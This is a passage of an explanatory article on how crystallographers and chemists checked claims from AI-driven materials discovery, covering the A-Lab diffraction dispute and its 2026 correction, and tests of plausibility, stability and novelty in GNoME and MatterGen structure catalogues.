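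The evidence is stronger for microscope images. Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen cite a survey in which 250 scientists had to tell real images from AI-generated ones. For most pairs, only 40 to 51% chose correctly, no better than guessing. Mike Rossner, an image-integrity consultant, told Chemistry World that AI-generated images lack the duplications and stray straight lines that ordinary image editing tends to leave. These results don't transfer directly to crystallography, where programs can test thousands of reflections against physical laws and a forger has to satisfy many constraints at once. Clegg calls the technique partly self-checking for this reason. A powder pattern offers much less protection against fabrication.

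Reeves-McLaren and Moth-Lund Christensen found no case focused on this use of AI among the nearly 60,000 records in Retraction Watch's database. This is only weak reassurance, because a forgery made with the tools of 2025 might not surface until the 2030s. Some of the human frauds came to light within a year or two, but others took most of a decade. The two researchers recommend that journals require the instrument's raw files in a structured format, so that a reviewer can compare the published pattern with what the detector recorded.

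## Confirming a prediction and ruling out alternatives in the A-Lab results

The dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, was about what its powders contained. Its robots did make the powders and measure their diffraction patterns, and nobody has accused the team of altering data. The dispute depends on the difference between two tests. In a confirmation test, a chemist checks whether the predicted material fits the data. In an elimination test, the chemist checks whether any known material fits equally well.

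A claim to have made a new material needs evidence that confirms the prediction and rules out alternatives. Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab's main critics, give the example of reacting three elements, X, Y and Z, to make the compound XYZ. The same ingredients could also produce XY, XZ, YZ or XY₂Z₄, or fail to react, and any of these outcomes could account for some of the peaks in the diffraction pattern. A good fit for XYZ is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested the alternatives. Leeman and colleagues call looking only for confirmation a "positive testing strategy" and describe its misuse as a well-known cognitive bias.

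They also say that a chemist should not infer a new material if known ones explain the data adequately. Similarly, if a model with high symmetry fits about as well as one with low symmetry, the chemist should choose the high-symmetry model. Lowering the symmetry adds adjustable parameters, which makes overfitting easier.

### How the A-Lab works

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the laboratory and its first long run. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, choosing compounds marked as theoretical, meaning that the ICSD had no record of them. It kept only compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and cross-checked these predictions against a similar database from Google DeepMind. It then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook of inorganic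 substances or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should survive in air. The team picked 58 whose ingredients it could easily get.

The laboratory took each target through the same steps:

1. A machine-learning model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature.
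2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An X-ray instrument spent eight minutes recording a powder pattern between 10 and 100 degrees.
4. Neural networks identified the substances in the powder. Another program then carried out a Rietveld refinement to estimate how much of the sample's weight each one made up.
5. If the target made up half the sample or less, an algorithm proposed another recipe. It stopped when the target passed half or when it ran out of recipes.

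The last step sometimes worked very well. Early attempts to make CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced a mixture of calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which would release almost no energy by reacting further. The algorithm found ingredients that reacted through a different intermediate, and the yield reached 75%.

The original abstract, reproduced in the literature index QxMD, reports "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" after 17 days. People then made two more by regrinding and reheating samples or raising the temperature, for a total of 43. Requiring the target to make up only half the sample by weight is a lenient standard in solid-state chemistry. Chemists normally aim for a nearly pure product, partly because most measurements of composition average over everything in the powder. According to Leeman and colleagues, seven of the 43 samples did not reach even half target by weight, and the A-Lab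 team classed them as partial successes.

### What the software compared

The A-Lab did rule out some alternatives. For each target, the team trained neural networks on simulated patterns of the target and of known ICSD compounds that shared its elements. A hundred versions of the network then classified each measured pattern, and the share that agreed was the confidence score. However, the networks could only identify substances in their training data, and the team gave the A-Lab no earlier experimental reports of the targets. If withholding those reports also excluded disordered compounds with the same composition, the networks could not have identified the most likely alternative, however well it fitted.

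The Rietveld program had a narrower job, which was to minimise Rwp, the usual measure of misfit for a powder pattern:

Rwp = √[Σ w(yo − yc)² / Σ w yo²]

Here yo and yc are the observed and calculated intensities at each angle, and w gives more weight to the more precise measurements. According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering Rwp and penalizing it for crashing the refinement software or taking too many steps without improvement. They trained it on eight patterns from a single compound, a lithium manganese oxide. They then tested it on three samples that mixed two known substances, and it got the proportions about right. Neither the training nor the test required it to choose between a predicted material and an alternative.

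A low Rwp, like a low R factor, is weak evidence for that choice. Suppose the sum in the denominator is 1,000,000 and the sum in the numerator is 10,000, so that Rwp is 0.100. A small peak that the model fails to explain might add 400 to the numerator, which raises Rwp only to 0.102. Slightly wrong peak shapes could add the same 400, but they would be a minor problem, whereas the unexplained peak could mean that the whole model is wrong. Leeman and colleagues conclude that no value of Rwp can show on its own that a model is even approximately correct.

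### The four kinds of error

*Nature* published the A-Lab paper on 29 November 2023. Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media and in a letter to the journal, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Palgrave later told Chemistry World that the Rietveld refinement was at a "completely novice human level". Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, offered to work on a fuller analysis, which their team posted in January 2024 as *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*. *PRX Energy* published it that March.

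The critics examined all 43 products and graded the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. They found four kinds of error.

| Error | Claims affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The team changed the model to match the data | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

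The counts add up to more than 36 because many claims had several errors. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none.

Ba₂ZrSnO₆ had three of the four problems. The published fit left several clear peaks unexplained. The critics could account for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: two unreacted ingredients (tin oxide and zirconium oxide) and two barium compounds already in the ICSD. The team had also fitted a structure in which zirconium and tin share positions, whereas the Materials Project had predicted separate positions for them.

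The A-Lab paper describes this kind of substitution openly. When the automatic refinement fitted poorly and the team suspected disorder, the team refined the pattern again by hand, using a disordered version of the target. This is a reasonable way to identify the powder. But if the disordered version fits, the original prediction has failed, and the chemist has to check whether the disordered compound is new. In most of these cases, the critics found it already in the ICSD.

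The third error was the most common, affecting two-thirds of the claims. In one case, the measurement could not have distinguished the A-Lab's target, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, from a known vanadium oxide. Magnesium and copper occupy separate positions in the target but share positions in the known compound. The main difference between the two compounds' diffraction patterns is a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10.

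Leeman and colleagues accept that the laboratory probably made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other researchers had already reported all three, so the critics conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials. The most convincing of the three is CaFe₂P₂O₉, which mineralogists described in 2023 as the natural mineral crocobelonite. According to the A-Lab team's supplement, the mineralogists' report came out after the A-Lab paper was submitted, so the prediction passed a fair test even though the compound no longer counts as a discovery.

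The critique relies on patterns reconstructed by tracing the published graphs, because the original measurements were not available in usable form. It says that this gives poorer data and that its fits are not definitive. It also does not refine an alternative for every compound. For many, it only lists known substances whose peaks seem to match.

### Mg₃NiO₄ in numbers

The evidence for one target can be checked with a calculator. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the same crystal structure as table salt, with four metal atoms in each cubic cell. The Materials Project predicted a compound, Mg₃NiO₄, in which three of those atoms are magnesium and the fourth is nickel, with the nickel in the same position in every cell. If the nickel is at the corners of the cube, the magnesium is at the centres of the faces.

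This order should produce an extra peak. Think of the crystal as a stack of layers, half a cell apart. One layer contains equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms, and the next contains only magnesium. For the reflection in question, waves from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so the crystal scatters only the difference between them. Counting electrons, with 28 for nickel and 12 for magnesium, the difference for each cell is

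(28 + 12) − (12 + 12) = 16

The oxygen atoms cancel out. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer has the same average content, so the difference is zero and there is no peak.

The peak's position follows from Bragg's law, which relates the angle of a reflection to the spacing of the layers that produce it. With the usual copper X-rays, whose wavelength is 1.5406 ångströms, and the cell edge of 4.20311 ångströms in the team's own structure file,

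sin θ = 1.5406 / (2 × 4.20311) = 0.183

so θ is 10.56 degrees. Powder patterns are plotted against 2θ, which puts the peak at 21.1 degrees. Leeman and colleagues found no peak there. The team's file also had the metals mixed, although the prediction had them ordered.

The cell edge helps to identify what the powder was instead. In many random mixtures, the edge changes roughly in proportion to the composition, a rule of thumb called Vegard's law. It is 4.214 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide. The measured value therefore gives a nickel share of

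(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.0109 / 0.0422 = 0.26

Nickel should make up 0.25 of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄. The powder was a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in the proportions that had gone into the crucible. Chemists have studied such mixtures for decades.

Leeman and colleagues say that the match is exact, but the rule is less precise than that suggests. For a known mixture with equal amounts of the two metals and an edge of 4.1889 ångströms, the same calculation gives a nickel share of 0.59 instead of 0.50. The edge also can't exclude order, since an ordered crystal with the same composition might have a similar edge. The edge shows that the two oxides had combined into one substance, and the missing peak shows that the metals in it were disordered.

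The two sides hardly disagree about the Mg₃NiO₄ powder. The A-Lab's first attempt to make it failed, and people reground the product and heated it again. The team's supplement cites a 1992 paper that describes the same composition with the same disordered structure. The corrected *Nature* paper still counts Mg₃NiO₄ as a success after human help.

### Lead–antimony oxides, where X-rays cannot decide

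Five of the claimed compounds were oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal, all with variants of the pyrochlore structure. For the tin compound, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the Materials Project predicted that tin and antimony would occupy separate positions. Chemists had reported a compound with the same composition in 1986, with the two metals mixed at random.

The calculation that worked for Mg₃NiO₄ doesn't help here. The strength of an ordering peak depends on the square of the difference in electron count between the two elements being ordered. For nickel and magnesium, the square is 16², or 256. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so the square is 1, and the crystal also contains lead, which has 82 electrons and scatters much more strongly than either. The calculated patterns for the ordered and disordered versions are almost identical, so neither a perfect fit to the ordered model nor a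 missing ordering peak would show whether the tin and antimony are ordered.

Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. They conclude that this is the more likely explanation, which is sensible because it doesn't require a new compound. But the evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than for the one about Mg₃NiO₄, where an expected peak was missing. The third error the critics identify covers both kinds of case, so a count of 24 doesn't mean that 24 predictions were shown to be false. In some cases, the data can't distinguish the prediction from a known compound, and the critics say more than once that it might still be possible to make the ordered versions.

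X-rays can be more useful for some of the other pyrochlores. Iron has 26 electrons, about half as many as antimony, so order between those two elements should be much easier to see.

Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's products had identical patterns because they were variants of one structure with different metals substituted in. The software treated each composition as a separate compound. Latturner thought the approach interesting and worth publishing at a high level, but said a knowledgeable person still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

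### The replies and the 2026 correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the two scientists who led the project, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He said he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat reports that he also presented new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. This evidence supports the claim that the intended elements were present, but it can't show how the atoms were arranged, and in a powder of several substances it may not show which substance contained which element.

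Ceder's group also argued that the A-Lab was a quick way to prove that a substance can be made, leaving human chemists to improve the recipe. The critics reject even this claim, arguing that the data for at least 40 of the 43 compounds can be read as showing that the predicted material did not form.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 with *Author Correction*, which reports that they reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the laboratory's 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known substances. They removed one more compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had included it in the training data by mistake. Reviewers assessed the new analysis.

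The correction also changed what the paper claims. The authors write that they had meant "new" in the sense of new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The title used to promise "novel materials" and now refers to "inorganic materials". (In the PubMed Central copy, a one-sentence summary below the abstract still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.)

The critique and the correction both use the number 36, but they count different things. The critics' 36 are the original full successes, made up of 34 that the laboratory achieved unaided and two that needed human help. The correction's 36 come from the unaided results only:

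41 − 1 removed − 4 inconclusive = 36

Those 41 included the seven partial successes. Excluding Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ left only 33 unaided full successes, so at least three of the 36 confirmed compounds must be partial successes that the critics' table of errors doesn't cover. The figures "errors in 35 of 36" and "36 confirmed" therefore refer to different sets of compounds and aren't directly comparable.

### Where the two sides still differ

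Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as the target. In the new analysis, the team tested whether any known substance other than the target could explain the peaks, and compared the quality of the fits. It reports that a satisfactory fit required the target in all 36 confirmed cases. But the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partly disordered version of it, so a known disordered compound counts as the target. The critics see that compound as the main alternative to rule out. The two sides can therefore disagree about whether a synthesis succeeded even if they agree about where the atoms in the powder are.

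The team's rule has a practical basis. The calculations can't handle a position that is part tin and part antimony, so databases such as the Materials Project store an ordered stand-in. Accepting the disordered version is fair if the aim is to find out whether the laboratory can make roughly the predicted material. The critics reply that the ordered and disordered versions are different materials, because disorder can change magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. For a claim of discovery, the critics have the better argument, because a prediction whose only new feature is the order of its atoms has not come true if the atoms are disordered.

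Other disagreements are about facts. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, the original fit left several peaks unexplained. The critics matched all of them to chromium oxide and fitted the rest of the pattern with a known phosphate that contains titanium but no chromium. If they are right, the chromium never entered the phosphate, and the powder contained no version of the target, ordered or disordered. Mapping the elements grain by grain, as the A-Lab team did for one of its failed targets, should settle the question.

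Ba₂ZrSnO₆ poses a similar problem. In the critics' fit, its known disordered version makes up only 21% of the sample by weight, far below the A-Lab's threshold. Leeman and colleagues report that a third group studied another claimed compound, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, and found that its atoms stack differently than predicted.

The supplement leaves few compounds that could strictly be called new. It covers 42 compounds, the original 43 without Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, and for 38 of them Szymanski and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the same or a closely related compound. They found no earlier report for the other four, CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. These four are the best candidates for something new to science, but they also have some of the weakest evidence. The critics consider the fits for KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄ too poor to mean anything. CaNi(PO₃)₄ should have almost the same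 diffraction pattern as a known phosphate that contains nickel but no calcium, so without a measurement of composition, the pattern can't show that calcium is in the crystal.

The correction is better evidence on these factual points than the original paper, because people checked rival explanations and reviewers examined the results, but it is still the team's assessment of its own samples. The critics are independent, but they worked from traced graphs. The most useful next step would be for a group with no stake in the result to refine the original patterns, starting with the claims whose fits the critics called meaningless.

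### Which existing checks would have caught the errors

Each type of error has a fairly obvious check, and crystallographers already use most of them.

| Error | Check |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit | Look at the plotted pattern, or have a program flag large unexplained peaks |
| Changed model | Compare the submitted structure file with the original prediction |
| No evidence of order | Fit ordered and disordered models and compare them where their patterns differ |
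| Already known | Search the databases and the literature again before publication |

A program could do the first two. checkCIF already flags leftover electron density in single-crystal structures, and a test for leftover peaks would do the same for powders. Comparing the file with the prediction is easier still. The critics ran a program that works out a structure's symmetry from the positions of its atoms, and for several compounds the result differed from the symmetry claimed in the paper.

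According to the critics' table of errors, these two checks would have missed 14 of the 35 flawed claims. A test for poor fits would have stopped 18, and comparing the files with the predictions would have stopped three more. One of the 14 was a compound already in the ICSD. In the other 13, the only fault was the lack of evidence for order. The team had fitted the structure it predicted, and the fit was not obviously bad, so confirming the prediction can't catch such errors, however strictly a laboratory does it.

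checkCIF might have raised the right question about some of them. In the ordered pyrochlore models, the atoms sit almost exactly where they would in the disordered crystal. ADDSYM, which searches for missed symmetry without distinguishing the metals, should therefore suggest the higher symmetry of the disordered version, though it would also do so if the metals really were ordered. Someone would still have to fit both models, and for tin and antimony even that would end in a tie.

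A better search for known compounds would have helped more. The team did search before choosing its targets, but the same compound can appear under formulas that look different. MgTi₄(PO₄)₆ is Mg₀.₅Ti₂(PO₄)₃ with every number doubled, and Mg₃NiO₄ is one composition in a continuous series that a paper may describe with a single general formula. A search program would have to compare formulas by the ratios of their elements, allow for small differences and include disordered compounds. Many of the papers the supplement now cites date from the 1980s and 1990s, so they were available before the experiments began.

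## Plausibility, stability and novelty in catalogues of generated crystals

The A-Lab's critics had diffraction patterns to examine. Most crystals that AI systems propose exist only as computer files, so nobody can calculate an R factor for them or search a difference map for missing atoms. Researchers instead test whether a proposed crystal is plausible, stable and new. Programs can run all three tests on huge numbers of files, but a structure can pass any one of them and fail the other two.

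The best-known catalogue came from GNoME, a machine-learning system at Google DeepMind. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) reported 2.2 million structures calculated to be stable against all previously known materials. About 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. The team counted 48,000 previously known stable materials. Other systems, such as Microsoft's MatterGen, generate crystals designed to have a requested property.

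### Plausibility

A plausible structure obeys the ordinary rules of chemistry. Its atoms don't overlap, its positive and negative charges cancel, and its symmetry occurs in real crystals. Some generators are language models that write crystal files as text, so a program also has to check that each file is internally consistent, for example that the listed atoms fit the stated space group.

The chemical tests are usually loose. Developers typically accept a structure if no two atoms are closer than 0.5 or 0.7 ångströms and some assignment of charges adds up to zero, according to Song and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for better rules. In table salt, neighbouring sodium and chlorine ions are 2.82 ångströms apart. If a salt crystal were squashed to a quarter of its length in one direction, its closest ions would be 0.705 ångströms apart and it would still pass.

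Song and colleagues scale the limit to the size of the ions. For each contact between a positive and a negative ion, they calculate

ρ = d / (r₊ + r₋)

where d is the distance and r₊ and r₋ are the standard radii of the two ions. The smallest ρ in the crystal must be at least 0.804 in the stricter version of the rule. The radii for salt are 1.02 and 1.81 ångströms, so ρ is 2.82/2.83, or about 1. Shortening the crystal by 25% in one direction brings ρ down to about 0.75, which fails.

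The other seven rules check for different faults, such as an over-expanded crystal, two positive ions bonded to each other, or too many distinct atomic positions, so the rule a structure fails suggests what is wrong with it. On the benchmark of damaged structures, the full set caught 87.9%, while the two distance cutoffs caught only 1.6% and 3.2%.

That comparison overstates the new rules' advantage, because they rejected 17% of genuine structures. When the distance cutoff was tightened to reject the same share, it caught about 34% of the damage, and the rules caught 2.6 times as much. The benchmark was also not a fair measure of the charge test, which caught nothing because it relies on the chemical formula, and every kind of damage left the formula unchanged.

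Stricter rules reject more real crystals. On a separate set of structures, the looser version of the contact rule passed 99.2% of genuine crystals and caught 28.9% of damaged ones. All eight rules together passed 81.8% and caught 91.1%. Linus Pauling's 1929 rules are stricter still. Only 6.5% of the genuine ionic crystals satisfied all of rules two to five.

Song and colleagues also took 500 structures from each of seven generators. Nearly all passed the 0.7-ångström cutoff. For generators that place atoms freely, at most 2.5% of the structures to which a program could assign charges passed all eight rules. The figure was 30 to 46% for generators that build in symmetry, and 64% for a standard set of crystals from the Materials Project. Much of the gap came from the rule about distinct positions, which real crystals can also break, so a structure that failed is not necessarily chemically impossible.

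### Stability

The usual measure of stability is the energy above the hull. It compares a compound's calculated energy with that of the most stable mixture of competing substances that has the same overall composition. (On a plot of energy against composition, the most stable substances form a lower boundary called the convex hull.)

Take Mg₃NiO₄, one of the A-Lab's targets, which could separate into magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Three-quarters of its atoms would go into the magnesium oxide and one-quarter into the nickel oxide. Suppose the two oxides have energies of −3.00 and −1.20 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The energy of the mixture is

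0.75 × (−3.00) + 0.25 × (−1.20) = −2.55

If the ordered compound's calculated energy is −2.53 eV per atom, it is 0.02 eV per atom above the hull and could release energy by separating. If the energy is −2.56, the compound is more stable than the mixture and becomes part of the hull against which other compounds are compared. The result therefore depends on which substances are in the database, and a compound can look stable because nobody has calculated the energy of the substance that would put it above the hull.

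These energies normally describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, nature favours disorder, because there are many more ways to arrange atoms randomly than in one fixed pattern. For two elements sharing the metal positions in shares x and 1 − x, mixing lowers the free energy per metal atom by

−kT [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. With x = 0.25 and a furnace at 1,300 kelvin, this is 0.063 eV. Only half the atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are metals, so the benefit is about 0.03 eV per atom. Suppose the random version has an energy of −2.54 at absolute zero, which makes it slightly less stable than the ordered version at −2.56. In the furnace it drops to about −2.57 and wins, so the calculation has predicted the wrong arrangement. The A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ did come out disordered.

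The energy above the hull is also an imperfect guide to whether a crystal can exist. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room pressure but lasts indefinitely because its atoms can't easily rearrange. In published data that Song and colleagues analysed, 41.7% of the experimentally recorded crystals were metastable like this. Comparing total energies also doesn't reveal dynamic instability, which means that a small push would send a structure's atoms towards a different arrangement. Of the structures on the hull, 35.6% were dynamically unstable.

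### Novelty

A catalogue usually counts a structure as new if it matches nothing in the reference databases. *LeMat-Bulk* (2025) notes that the field has no universally accepted benchmark for this, so the number of structures counted as new depends on the matching rule.

*MC3D* (2025), which combines three databases of known inorganic compounds, uses a typical procedure for finding duplicates. It groups structures by chemical formula, divides each group by space group, and compares the atomic positions within each subgroup. It deliberately uses a tight tolerance for symmetry to avoid merging different structures, at the risk of counting one structure twice. This is sensible for MC3D because a later calculation should expose the remaining duplicates, but in a test of novelty it makes known materials look new.

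The rule can change the answer completely. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas added to the ICSD since 1980. It found no overlap in its main comparison, then tried two looser ones:

| What has to match | GNoME entries with a match |
|---|---|
| The set of elements | 3.6% |
| The pattern of proportions, whatever the elements | 76.8% |

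Almost all the entries appear to contain new combinations of elements, though most have familiar proportions. The 5,000 entries came from a curated subset, so they may not represent the whole catalogue. Sharing a pattern such as ABC₃ is weak evidence that two crystals have the same structure, but these figures are consistent with a system that mostly puts new combinations of elements into familiar arrangements.

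Disorder also makes duplicates harder to detect, because a program that compares ordered structures may not match a disordered version of a compound to the ordered one. *SWORD* (2026) gives ordered and disordered crystals labels based on their symmetry and occupied positions. By these labels, 46.2% of the ICSD entries it processed were duplicates. The user can choose how different the mixing proportions must be before two disordered entries count as separate.

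Three cases show how the tests can disagree.

| Structure | Plausible? | Stable? | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Yes | No, graphite has lower energy | No |
| A random jumble of atoms | No | No | Yes |
| A known alloy with near-identical metals forced into separate positions | No, the order is improbable | Yes, at absolute zero | Only by its formula |

Generators also tend to trade stability against novelty. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four AI techniques with two simple methods. One of the simple methods, swapping ions in known compounds, was better at producing new, stable materials, but many closely resembled the originals. The AI techniques were better at proposing new frameworks.

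### The critique of GNoME

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists with decades of experience in making new compounds, examined GNoME's results by hand. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), they found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once credible, novel and useful.

Some entries conflict with basic chemistry. TbSmF₃₀, for example, has 30 fluorines for one terbium and one samarium. The two metals normally have charges of +3 each, enough to balance only six fluoride ions. The proposed crystal holds much of the remaining fluorine as F₂ molecules, some of which link the metal atoms in a way nobody has seen in a known fluoride. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries come from the difficulty of calculating a solid's stability relative to a gas.

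Artificial order was a much more common problem. For example, the catalogue lists Tb₁₆Ho(ErIr₄)₃. Terbium, holmium and erbium are neighbouring rare-earth metals with very similar chemistry, and in a real alloy they would almost certainly share positions at random. If Ln stands for any of the three, the formula becomes Ln₂₀Ir₁₂, or Ln₅Ir₃, a structure known for nearly all the rare earths. GNoME's version gives each metal its own positions, which lowers the symmetry and makes the crystal look new.

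The four most common space groups among GNoME's 384,870 listed structures all lack an inversion centre, and together they account for about 34% of the list. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common space groups lacks an inversion centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten entries at random and found a matching structure in the ICSD for every one, usually with higher symmetry. Chemists normally count a new composition in a known structure type as a new compound, as Cheetham and Seshadri note, so these matches don't show that all ten compounds were known. Ten is also a small sample. Even if 26% of the catalogue had entirely new structure types, there would be about a 5% chance of drawing none in ten. Cheetham and Seshadri expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not found any.

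Their point about usefulness applies to more entries. They count 18,138 compounds of the radioactive and extremely scarce elements promethium, actinium and protactinium, and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium and plutonium. Together they make up nearly 11% of the list. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so hardly anyone could make a useful quantity of an actinium compound, however stable it was.

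DeepMind told The Register that it stood by "all claims" in the GNoME paper, according to Silicon Republic. That doesn't answer the objection about disorder, which later calculations support. Song and colleagues used a rule that no more than two-thirds of the atoms in a cell may occupy positions unrelated by symmetry, which about 8% of real crystals break. They sampled 5,000 structures from a larger GNoME release and found that 40.6% broke it.

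To see why so many failed, Song and colleagues checked 150 of the failing structures for pairs of near-identical elements, such as zirconium and hafnium, and found them in 113. Giving both elements in a pair the same label, without moving any atoms, brought 78% of the 113 within the limit. If the 150 are typical, about 24% of GNoME's structures break the rule only because the catalogue distinguishes between elements that are nearly interchangeable.

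They then calculated the energy of every distinct arrangement for 23 of these entries. Swapping the elements around typically raised the energy by 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 in ten experimental crystals. The arrangements were interchangeable below room temperature in 18 of the 23 entries, but in none of the experimental crystals. For those 18, the order that makes the entry look new is unlikely to survive in a real sample.

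These structures had still passed the energy test properly. When Song and colleagues relaxed the atoms in 150 GNoME structures, the typical structure released less than 0.001 eV per atom, so the atoms were already close to a local energy minimum.

Chemists have made some of the predicted compounds. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found seventeen of GNoME's 554,054 released structures among recent additions to the ICSD. That fraction isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

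### Exact and near duplicates

Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, and his doctoral student Daniel Widdowson used geometry alone to look for repeated structures. A crystal has infinitely many possible unit cells, so two very different CIFs can describe the same arrangement. Their method describes each crystal by distances between atoms, which stay the same whichever cell the file uses.

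*Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* (Chawla, 2025) brought their results to a wider audience in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2025. It reported that they had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME, 43 triplets and one quadruplet. More than 10% of the structures listed as stable might be near duplicates of existing crystals, often with an atom or two replaced. Critics had called for the GNoME paper to be retracted.

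The exact duplicates involve at most about 2,600 entries, or 0.7% of the catalogue, but they are more worrying as evidence about the process. If GNoME replaces one element with another, a simulation should then shift the atoms at least slightly to suit the new element. Widdowson told Chawla that near duplicates were therefore expected but exact ones were "difficult to justify".

Near duplicates are often harmless in a database of experiments, because chemists measure the same compound at different temperatures, repeat each other's work and refine old data again. In *Duplicate Dilemma* (2026), Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, all from the CCDC, say that Kurlin's work identified 8,343 near duplicates in the Cambridge Structural Database, or 0.62% of its entries. The method flags a pair when the two structures differ by less than 0.01 ångströms. Johnson and colleagues consider these duplicates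 a normal result of keeping every published measurement. A catalogue of discoveries has no comparable reason to list the same crystal twice.

Duplicates can also expose problems in experimental data. Kurlin's group reported five pairs of entries in the Cambridge database with identical coordinates but different elements, such as samarium in one entry and europium in the other. One pair had an innocent explanation, because the 1976 paper said that the platinum and palladium compounds had nearly the same positions. Kurlin (2026) reports in *Duplicate dilemma* that journals have retracted two papers. The investigation that uncovered the Section E frauds had missed two other pairs, published in 2006 and 2007.

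Kurlin objects to using any fixed tolerance to decide whether two crystals are the same. With a tolerance of 0.01 ångströms, crystal A may match B and B may match C, although A and C are 0.02 apart and don't match. A long enough chain of such matches could connect completely different crystals. *The importance of definitions in crystallography* (Anosova, Kurlin and Senechal, 2024) avoids this by defining two periodic structures as the same only if one can be moved and rotated to coincide exactly with the other.

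Exact matching has the opposite drawback of separating repeat measurements of one crystal. It is better to report the distance to the nearest known structure and let the reader judge novelty, as *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) does. A chemist learns much more from a distance of 0.02 ångströms than from the word "new". But the distance covers only geometry, and the method has to replace a disordered material with its closest periodic analogue, so someone still has to represent the disorder sensibly.

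### Was MatterGen's compound already known?

In January 2025 Microsoft's researchers published MatterGen in *Nature*, and chemists had made one compound as a demonstration. The model generated TaCr₂O₆, an ordered oxide of tantalum and chromium that should be very hard to compress. The sample was disordered, and the team gave its formula as Ta₁⁄₃Cr₂⁄₃O₂.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that this material was already known. Chemists reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and solved its structure in 1972. The atomic positions in the two structures agree within the measurement uncertainty once one structure is rotated by 90 degrees.

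MatterGen's training data held at least three ordered versions of the 1972 compound, under the formula TaCrO₄. The disordered compound was in the reference set that the team used to check for novelty, although Juelsholt writes in the abstract that it was in the training data. Neither set is reported to have contained TaCr₂O₆, and Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported that exact composition before.

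The novelty check could therefore fail to recognise an ordered structure as a version of a disordered one, or misjudge whether a ratio of 1:2 differs enough from 1:1 to count as new. A program that requires matching formulas would label TaCr₂O₆ new even if it handled disorder perfectly. But tantalum and chromium can mix in a continuous range of proportions in this structure, so counting every ratio as a discovery would give an endless supply of new materials. Juelsholt would count a new mixture if the combination or that region of compositions was unexplored, or if the exact proportions gave the best properties. TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition. Its measured bulk modulus (resistance to compression) was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known 1:1 compound.

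Juelsholt also refitted the published powder pattern and got Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, with 10% chromium oxide by weight as an impurity, compared with the 2% the original team had found. The original fit set the displacement parameters to zero, which is physically impossible. This distorts the proportions, because displacement and electron count can offset each other in a fit. A program could immediately flag a displacement parameter of zero.

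The exact composition is less certain than the error. Juelsholt had to guess at a correction for the instrument and says the new composition could also be wrong, although using other realistic displacement values in the fit barely changed it. If the chemists used two chromium atoms for every tantalum, the whole powder should have kept that ratio. Juelsholt's fit implies about 1.8 and the original about 2.1, both reasonably close, so the ingredients don't show which is right. The best way to settle the composition would be to measure the sample again on a well-characterised instrument.

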